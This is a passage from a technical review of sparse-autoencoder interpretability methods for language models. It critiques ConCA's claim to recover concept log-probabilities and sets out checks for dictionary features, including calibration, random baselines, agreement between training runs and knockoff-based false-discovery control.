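The advantage of LayerNorm is consistent and much larger than the variation between training runs, but its cause is less clear. The BatchNorm version also penalises exponentiated values, yet it scored about the same as p-annealing, which penalises the values directly. The type of normalisation therefore seems to matter more than whether the penalty applies to the values or their exponentials. No comparison changes only this while keeping the encoder and normalisation the same.

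LayerNorm again had the highest correlations on the Pythia models for 23 further concepts, such as sentiment, politeness and certainty. Liu and colleagues made the pairs for these concepts themselves, and some pairs don't isolate one concept. For example, "earth" and "flat-earth" stand for true and false, and "doctor" and "wizard" for real and fictional, but neither "earth" nor "doctor" is a statement that could be true.

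### What the correlations measure

Several aspects of the test could favour ConCA for reasons unrelated to log-posteriors. Liu and colleagues don't discuss the following points, and it is unknown how much each affects the scores.

The test compares probabilities with log-odds. If a feature were a perfect log-posterior, its exponential would be the probability p, which isn't proportional to the log-odds, ln p − ln(1 − p). This mismatch matters little by itself, because the correlation between p and the log-odds is 0.97 for the probabilities 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99.

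Taking exponentials does much more harm to features that represent strength. Suppose an ordinary feature is 0 on four words without a concept, and 4, 6, 8 and 10 on four words with it. Its correlation with the presence of the concept is 0.91. After exponentiation, the values on the last four words range from 55 to 22,026, and the correlation falls to 0.44 because the largest value outweighs the rest. LayerNorm tends to keep values in a narrow range, where exponentiation distorts them less. A fairer test would also report the correlations of ordinary features without exponentials.

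The classifier's score is also a linear function of the activation, as are ConCA's features before normalisation, but TopK features are not because most of their values are zero. A method can therefore do well by offering many varied linear functions, even if it has not separated the concepts usefully. Testing an encoder with random weights and the same normalisation would show how much of the correlation comes from this, but the paper reports no such baseline.

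Choosing the best of 32,768 features raises the scores further. It is unclear from the description of the test which words each correlation covers. If it covers only the words of one concept, 50 pairs provide 100 words, and the best of 32,768 unrelated random features would have a correlation of about 0.4. For the concept with four pairs, it would be about 0.97. Chance alone can't explain averages of 0.7 to 0.8, but it raises some methods' scores more than others'. A TopK autoencoder with k = 32 can activate at most 3,200 different features on 100 words, while nearly all of ConCA's features can vary. Choosing the features on one half of the words and measuring the correlation on the other half would reduce this problem.

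Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the values are probabilities, because correlation doesn't change when all values are shifted or multiplied by a positive number. Exponentials of 1,000 and 9,000 would give the same correlation as 0.1 and 0.9. The paper doesn't report whether the exponentials stay below 1 or match how often a concept occurs. The test therefore shows only that some features vary with a concept, which we would also expect if their values were ordinary strengths.

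### Results on other tasks

Liu and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on the word pairs. They trained classifiers on the features for 113 datasets, using 4 to 128 labelled examples. ConCA's features often gave better results than ordinary autoencoders' features, but the differences were not statistically significant. On eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance because they were translated or had names replaced, ConCA did better in nearly every case.

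Liu and colleagues also replaced 10,000 final-layer activations in Pythia-70M with each autoencoder's reconstructions. ConCA's reconstructions changed the model's predictions less than those of TopK and BatchTopK, and the BatchNorm version of ConCA changed them least. This is weak evidence that ConCA finds better concepts, because it doesn't limit the number of active features. A linear autoencoder with more features than dimensions can copy its input exactly, and the BatchNorm version is closest to linear because, after training, BatchNorm only applies a fixed scale and offset to each feature.

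In a final test, Liu and colleagues measured how selectively features respond when one concept changes. For each word pair, they took the 32 features whose values changed most and counted how many also changed rank considerably. The share was smaller with LayerNorm than with TopK and BatchTopK, and they interpret this as a sign that each concept affects fewer features. The measure compares ranks only within those 32 features, so it gives little information about how many of the other 32,736 also changed.

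### Enforcing the rules of probability

ConCA doesn't enforce two properties that log-posteriors must have. None can be above zero, and the exponentials of the log-posteriors for all the possible values of a concept must sum to 1. Basic LayerNorm works against the first property because it makes the outputs for each input average zero, so some must be positive unless they are all equal. The learned offsets usually used with LayerNorm can lower the outputs, but they aren't required to.

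Liu and colleagues suggest non-negativity and bounded ranges as alternatives to sparsity, citing work on bounded component analysis, but they test neither. Non-negativity adds nothing for the exponentials, which are always positive, and would be wrong for the logarithms, since a log-probability cannot be positive. An upper limit of 1 on the exponentials would be a real restriction, and it is easy to impose by making every z the negative of a ReLU output.

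The sum is harder to reconcile with the penalty. The theorem's list contains every value of every concept, so a yes/no concept contributes both ln p and ln(1 − p). If the exponentials were exact probabilities, they would sum to 1 for each concept. An L1 penalty on them would then equal the number of concepts on every input, so it could not favour one solution over another. ConCA's penalty has an effect only because the exponentials it penalises do not sum to 1 for each concept.

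One solution is to penalise only the "present" value of each concept. The "absent" value still has to be included, because a linear decoder can't compute ln(1 − p) from ln p. Raising p from 0.001 to 0.01 increases ln p by 2.3 and hardly changes ln(1 − p), while raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 reduces ln(1 − p) by 2.3 and hardly changes ln p. Concepts such as tense are more difficult because none of their values means "absent". For these, a penalty on entropy would favour a confident choice without favouring any particular value.

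A direct way to get valid log-probabilities would be to group the features by concept and apply a softmax within each group before taking logarithms. This would also restrict the scale of the values. ConCA can double its features and adjust its decoder to compensate, but doubling the logarithms of 0.9 and 0.1 gives the logarithms of 0.81 and 0.01, which do not sum to 1, so the softmax would rule it out. However, the researcher would have to decide in advance how many values each concept has, and a wrong grouping would cause the problems described for exclusive groups.

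It is unknown whether any such autoencoder would find the right concepts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem guarantees only a linear mixture, and that it is unclear whether their mixing matrix meets the conditions under which sparsity makes the solution unique. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* has a general theorem that reduces such questions to finding the intersection of two sets, but no one seems to have published an attempt to apply it to log-posteriors, or a reply to ConCA. Until someone proves uniqueness or measures calibration, a ConCA feature is better treated as a score for a concept than as its log-probability.

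## Checking that the constraints worked

An autoencoder can satisfy its constraints exactly and still learn the wrong features. TopK with k = 32 never activates more than 32 features, and a sigmoid never gives a value above 1, whatever the features represent. The checks in this table test the features themselves, starting with the checks that are easiest to run. The first two need neither labels nor a language model as judge.

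| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Reconstruction at equal L0 | The error is clearly higher than an ordinary autoencoder's at every L0 |
| 2. Dead and very frequent features | Many features are dead, or frequent ones have no identifiable role |
| 3. Explanations over the whole range of values | Accuracy falls to about 50% at low values |
| 4. Labelled concepts | The best feature misses many examples or has many false alarms |
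| 5. Calibration, for probabilities only | Stated and observed rates differ by more than chance |
| 6. Artificial data with known concepts | The error is low but the directions are wrong |
| 7. A second training run | Few features or groups of features recur |
| 8. Random baselines | An autoencoder with random parts scores about as well |
| 9. False discoveries | Fake features predict the outcome about as well as real ones |

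### Reconstruction at equal L0

The comparison needs an L0 measured on new text, where it may differ from the value chosen in training. Comparing an autoencoder with an L0 of 60 to one with an L0 of 90 is unfair because the second can use more features at once. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) recommend in *SAEBench* that each type be trained at several values of L0 between 20 and 200 and the results compared across that range. For features meant as probabilities, the expected number of concepts replaces L0.

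Many papers report the rise in the network's loss as a share recovered, but the rise itself is more informative. If the loss is 3.0 normally, 3.4 with reconstructions and 11.0 with the activations set to zero, the share recovered is (11.0 − 3.4)/(11.0 − 3.0) = 0.95. This is close to a perfect score of 1, even though the rise of 0.4 makes the model's perplexity about 1.5 times as high.

A good curve of reconstruction against L0 is not enough to show that the constraints worked. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could reconstruct everything with an L0 of 1 and explain nothing. For SAEBench, they trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven types on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000 to 65,000 features and L0 from 20 to 1,000. Their eight measures were reconstruction, automated interpretability, detection of labelled concepts,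 absorption, and four tests of whether changing some features alters one concept without altering others.

On Gemma, with an L0 below 100, BatchTopK reconstructed best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gating, nested dictionaries, p-annealing and a plain L1 penalty. The other measures gave different rankings. Nested dictionaries came first on five of the eight measures at the usual L0 values, and their lead grew with dictionary size. The L1 autoencoders, though worst at reconstruction, were best at detecting a concept from a single feature when L0 was above 200.

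A much worse curve is therefore a reason to reject a grouping constraint, but a slightly worse one is not. The advantage of nested dictionaries may also depend on the language model, since it didn't appear on the smaller Pythia model in a test of removing misleading links. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise between the measures, which is lower than the L0 found by using the similarity between directions to choose k.

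### Dead and very frequent features

The next step is to count how often each feature activates over several million tokens. A small sample exaggerates the number of dead features, because a feature that activates on average once per million tokens has a 37% chance of never activating in one million tokens and a 5% chance in three million. If many features are dead, the dictionary has fewer working features than its nominal size, which can distort comparisons between constraints.

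*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) gives evidence that many features active on more than 10% of tokens are not training errors, although researchers often regard them as such. The team took the frequent features of an autoencoder on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed their directions from all activations and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. The new autoencoder learned hardly any frequent features. When the team instead removed the directions of an equal number of rarer features, the new autoencoder still learned frequent ones. The frequent features must therefore reflect something in the network's activations.

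The same researchers identified roles for many of them:

- Some follow the distance from the start of the text, the paragraph or the sentence.
- Some raise or lower all tokens that begin with a particular letter. In the examples given, these features were active on 11% to 16% of tokens.
- Some affect how confident the network's predictions are, without favouring particular tokens.
- Some respond to parts of speech.

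Another group of features seems to change meaning from text to text. One pair of opposite features separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers increased the activation of such features while the model was writing, then had a language model judge which feature in the pair the resulting text matched. For the 11 most responsive pairs, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when it saw examples from the same text, but 53% to 80% when it saw examples from other texts. If this interpretation is right, no single concept describes such a feature, whatever constraint produced it.

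Each frequent feature is worth checking briefly before anyone penalises it, because it may be paired with a feature that points in the opposite direction, follow position in the text or favour one letter. A frequent feature with no such role is a more serious sign of failure. A penalty on frequency removes both kinds, so the autoencoder must spread information such as position over many rarer features or leave it out.

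### Explanations over the whole range of values

An explanation based only on a feature's highest values may not fit the rest. Cunningham and colleagues already tested for this in 2023 by scoring features on randomly chosen pieces of text. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, use a more systematic procedure:

1. Sort the examples on which a feature is active by its value, and divide them into ten equal groups.
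2. Show a language model four examples from each group and have it write an explanation.
3. Give the explanation to a language model as judge, with five new examples from each group and 50 examples on which the feature is inactive.
4. Compute the share of correct judgements for each group as well as overall.

Judges were less accurate on groups with lower values, but their accuracy fell more slowly for transcoders, which predict a component's output from its input, than for ordinary autoencoders. On Pythia-160M with k = 32, they were right about whole texts 79% of the time for transcoders and 70% for autoencoders, compared with 50% for guessing. Both used TopK, so the difference comes from what they were trained to predict, and changing that target can make low values more meaningful without changing the constraint.

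How much lower accuracy can acceptably be for weak examples depends on what the value is meant to represent. If it represents strength, weak examples can be less clear than strong ones. If every non-zero value counts as "present", accuracy near 50% in the lowest three groups means that nearly a third of all detections are unreliable. Raising the threshold above those groups removes those unreliable detections. The inactive examples should also include near misses, such as other words for searching when the explanation is "search".

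An evaluation needs two average scores, one unweighted and one weighted by how often each feature is active. Suppose a dictionary of 16,384 features has an L0 of 100, and 40 of the features are each active on 30% of tokens. These 40 account for 12 of the 100 features active on an average token, but a random sample of 500 features would include only about one of them. Sampling features in proportion to how often they are active corrects this underrepresentation. The two averages can lead to opposite conclusions, as they did for binary autoencoders on a small model.

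### Labelled concepts

Explanations start from a feature, but to find out what the feature misses, a researcher has to start from a concept and look at the inputs that contain it. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a feature that is active on all examples of a concept from one that is also inactive on everything else. The first condition is not enough, because a feature active on every token meets it for every concept. The error rate is also misleading for rare concepts, since a feature that is never active would be wrong about Arabic script on only 0.13% of Bricken and colleagues' tokens. Researchers can detect both problems with the F1 score, and a low F1 score with few false positives is a reason to look for absorption.

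A harder test is whether features detect concepts better than the activations they come from. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They used Gemma 2 9B's activations on the last token of each text. They trained five standard kinds of classifier directly on these activations, and another on 16 or 128 features from Gemma Scope's JumpReLU autoencoders. They chose the features whose average values differed most between the two answers.

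The researchers measured each classifier by AUC, the probability that it gives a random example with the concept a higher score than a random example without it. They then simulated choosing the method that did best on validation data for each task. When the options included feature-based classifiers, these were the best choice on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test AUC.

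Adding the features didn't help with as few as two training examples or with classes of very unequal size. In a direct comparison, they also didn't help when some labels were wrong. They usually did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French.

L0 was the only constraint that made much difference to these results. Autoencoders with a larger L0 gave better classifiers, which is further evidence against choosing a very small L0 for detecting concepts. The size of the dictionary hardly mattered, and replacing the feature values with 0 or 1 did not help significantly. Across eight training methods published in 2023 and 2024, newer ones were slightly better, but the trend was well within the noise.

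Peng and colleagues object that these tasks don't suit the method. A reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so they aren't surprised that classifiers trained on the activation do better. They recommend using autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, though they also cite some newer successes with known ones.

Kantamneni and colleagues describe an example that supports both sides. A feature for ungrammatical text was active on sentences that a standard dataset labelled grammatical, and many of those labels turned out to be doubtful. The majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 sentences. The feature led the researchers to the problem, but they later found that an ordinary classifier could have revealed it too. The argument for discovery is reasonable, but it makes checking explanations more important, because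 a discovery is false if the concept is given the wrong name.

### A calibration test

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether a value of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the concept is present. To test this for features meant as probabilities, the researcher takes labelled tokens not used in training, groups them by feature value, and compares each group's average value with the share of its tokens that have the concept.

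Suppose a feature's values on 200 tokens lie between 0.7 and 0.9 and average 0.8, and 90 of those tokens carry the concept, a rate of 0.45. If the feature were calibrated, about 160 of the tokens would carry the concept, give or take about 6. Chance can't explain a gap this large, so the feature's values overstate the probability that the concept is present.

Averaging the gaps over all tokens can hide such a result. If these 200 tokens belong to a sample of 10,000 and the other 9,800 have accurate values near zero, the average gap is only 0.02 × 0.35 = 0.007. The groups with high values need checking separately.

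The other mistake is to use a test set in which the concept is far more common than in ordinary text. Suppose half of the test tokens have the concept, and 90% of the tokens with values around 0.9 have it. In text where only 1% of tokens have the concept, only about 8% of the tokens with those values would have it, because there are 99 tokens without the concept for each token with it. For rare concepts, it is still sensible to label extra tokens that have high values, provided that the calculation weights each group by its share of ordinary text.

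### Recalibration after training

Miscalibration doesn't always require retraining. With enough labels, a researcher can fit a rising curve that converts feature values to probabilities, and the feature's own range then doesn't matter. Here is an invented example for a ReLU feature with no upper limit:

| Feature value | Labelled tokens | With the concept | Observed rate | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
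| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Above 0, up to 2 | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Above 2, up to 5 | 100 | 26 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Above 5 | 100 | 97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The two middle rates are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression merges their groups and gives both the rate 56/200 = 0.28. With fewer labels, an S-shaped logistic curve is safer because it has only two numbers to fit. Either way, the researcher should fit the curve on one set of labels, test it on another, and refit it for text in which the concept is more or less common.

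A bounded range is therefore not necessary for usable probabilities, nor is it sufficient, as the overconfident feature above shows. The same procedure would lower that feature's 0.8 to about 0.45. It would also show whether the exponentials of ConCA's values behave like probabilities, which correlations on word pairs do not establish.

A rising curve that maps feature values to probabilities can't fix a feature that ranks inputs in the wrong order, and it gives all inputs with the same value the same probability. If an "animal" feature is zero on dogs, dogs get the low probability assigned to zero. Checking only whether the probabilities are calibrated on average would hide this error. Correcting it requires changing the training or using additional features.

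### Artificial data with known concepts

No labelled dataset covers all the concepts in a language model, but a researcher who constructs artificial activations knows every direction in them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of them in each activation. They favoured the autoencoders by matching these numbers, with exactly 3,200 features and an L0 of 20.

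When all concepts were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and nested dictionaries explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the concepts' directions. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. When some concepts were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the other three found 7% to 9%, nearly all among the most common concepts.

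Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves fewer wrong solutions for training to settle on. The limit wasn't accurate for these data, since the number of concepts per activation had a standard deviation of about 4.5. The failures probably come from the training process rather than a lack of information, because random directions in 100 dimensions have a spark of 101, so there is only one way to write an activation with 50 or fewer of them.

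BatchTopK recovered every direction in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, which contained at most 50 concepts. A test of a new constraint should therefore have many more concepts than dimensions. If the constraint concerns groups, the test should also include concepts that contain or exclude one another. Korznikov and colleagues' main experiment used only independent concepts, so it provides little evidence about the benefits of nesting.

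### Agreement between training runs

If a constraint determines the dictionary, a second run from a different random start should produce the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose pair the features of two runs so that their total similarity is as high as possible, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They count a feature as shared if it has the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two TopK autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features by this rule. Even with nine runs, about 35% of the features in one run had no match in any other.

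Larger dictionaries and larger values of k lowered agreement between runs, while longer training raised it. Agreement was higher for autoencoders with an L1 penalty and for gated ones. Features that appeared in only one run were often meaningful, so a single run will miss some concepts. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.87, but its similarity to the feature it was paired with in the other run was 0.10.

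Groups of features can also agree between runs even when the individual features don't match well. Suppose one run has three features with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. No feature in one run has a similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so none counts as shared, yet both sets span the same three dimensions.

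In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this effect on artificial data and argue that it explains much of the disagreement in language models. They also found that recurring features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others had little effect individually and were mostly rare features for particular surface forms. These findings favour constraints that treat a block of features as one unit, and they make a low share of matching features less worrying when the unmatched ones have little effect.

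Two runs can agree and both be wrong, because training rewards absorption in every run. For example, both can learn an "animal" feature that does not activate on dogs. The checks on labelled concepts and artificial data are needed to detect errors that recur across runs.

### Random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether common scores depend on what an autoencoder has learned. They trained autoencoders with about 74,000 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, keeping some parts at or near their random starting values. One version had a frozen decoder, and another had a frozen encoder. In a third, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions.

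The third version came close to full training. With JumpReLU and an L0 of 160, it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for full training. With BatchTopK, its features scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90. This result is less damaging than it sounds, because the restriction leaves the directions plenty of freedom. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction, such as a concept's. That is a strong match, since two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

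The fully frozen versions are a better test, and they did much worse on some measures. They explained only 58% and 60% of the variance. In a test that changes one fact about a city while preserving others, they scored about 0.6, versus about 0.73 for full training. But at an L0 of 225, the frozen decoder matched full training at detecting a labelled concept from the single best feature. Both scored 0.70, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65. With so many features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

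An increase of a few hundredths in single-feature detection is therefore weak evidence that a constraint worked. A larger gap between the trained autoencoder and a frozen one with the same constraint would be more convincing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not as a rejection of the method.

Another baseline trains the autoencoder as usual but on a language model with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, explanations scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. As a control, the researchers kept a model's trained weights but replaced each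 token's input vector with fresh random noise, and scores fell to about chance.

The random networks probably pass on structure already in the text. A feature for a single word is easy to explain, and a network needs no training to keep different words apart. Heap and colleagues therefore used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models but not in those of the random ones, so the trained models contained more abstract features.

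The main experiments all used TopK, so they can't show which constraint best finds what a network has learned. They do show that sparsity and high explanation scores together are not evidence of learning. Heap and colleagues stress that autoencoders may still find meaningful features in trained models. In the chess and Othello experiments, for instance, random networks gave much lower scores, perhaps because it is harder to work out the state of a board from a list of moves than to identify a word in a text.

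### False discoveries

Searching a large dictionary for features that predict an outcome can produce many false positives. If 32,768 features have nothing to do with a text's sentiment, testing each one at a 5% false positive rate will still flag about 1,600 of them. These errors matter most in discovery, the use that Peng and colleagues recommend.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses knockoffs, which are fake copies of the features, to estimate how many features seem related to an outcome only by chance. The copies imitate the correlations among the real features but are created without using the outcome labels. Enkhbayar then trains a classifier on both sets and scores each feature by the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight. A feature with no real connection to the outcome should be equally likely to score positive or negative, so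 the number of large negative scores gives an estimate of how many large positive ones are due to chance.

Enkhbayar applied this method to the 512 features with the highest average values in one layer of Pythia-70M, using film reviews as the data. It selected 129 features with a target of at most 10% false discoveries on average. For 129 selections, the threshold rule allows at most 11 equally large negative scores, since (1 + 11)/129 is just below 0.1.

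Enkhbayar describes the remaining 75% as noise or spurious correlations, which is too strong because those features may represent other concepts or repeat information about sentiment that similar features already provide. The experiment also covers only one small model, one task and one random seed, and choosing the features with the highest averages leaves out most rare concepts.

The guarantee also requires the copies to follow the same distribution as the original features, but Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian. A Gaussian copy takes negative values and is almost never exactly zero, whereas a sparse non-negative feature is zero on most inputs. The mismatch is even greater for binary features. The 10% limit is therefore approximate at best, and a stricter test would need copies that are sparse in the same way as the features.
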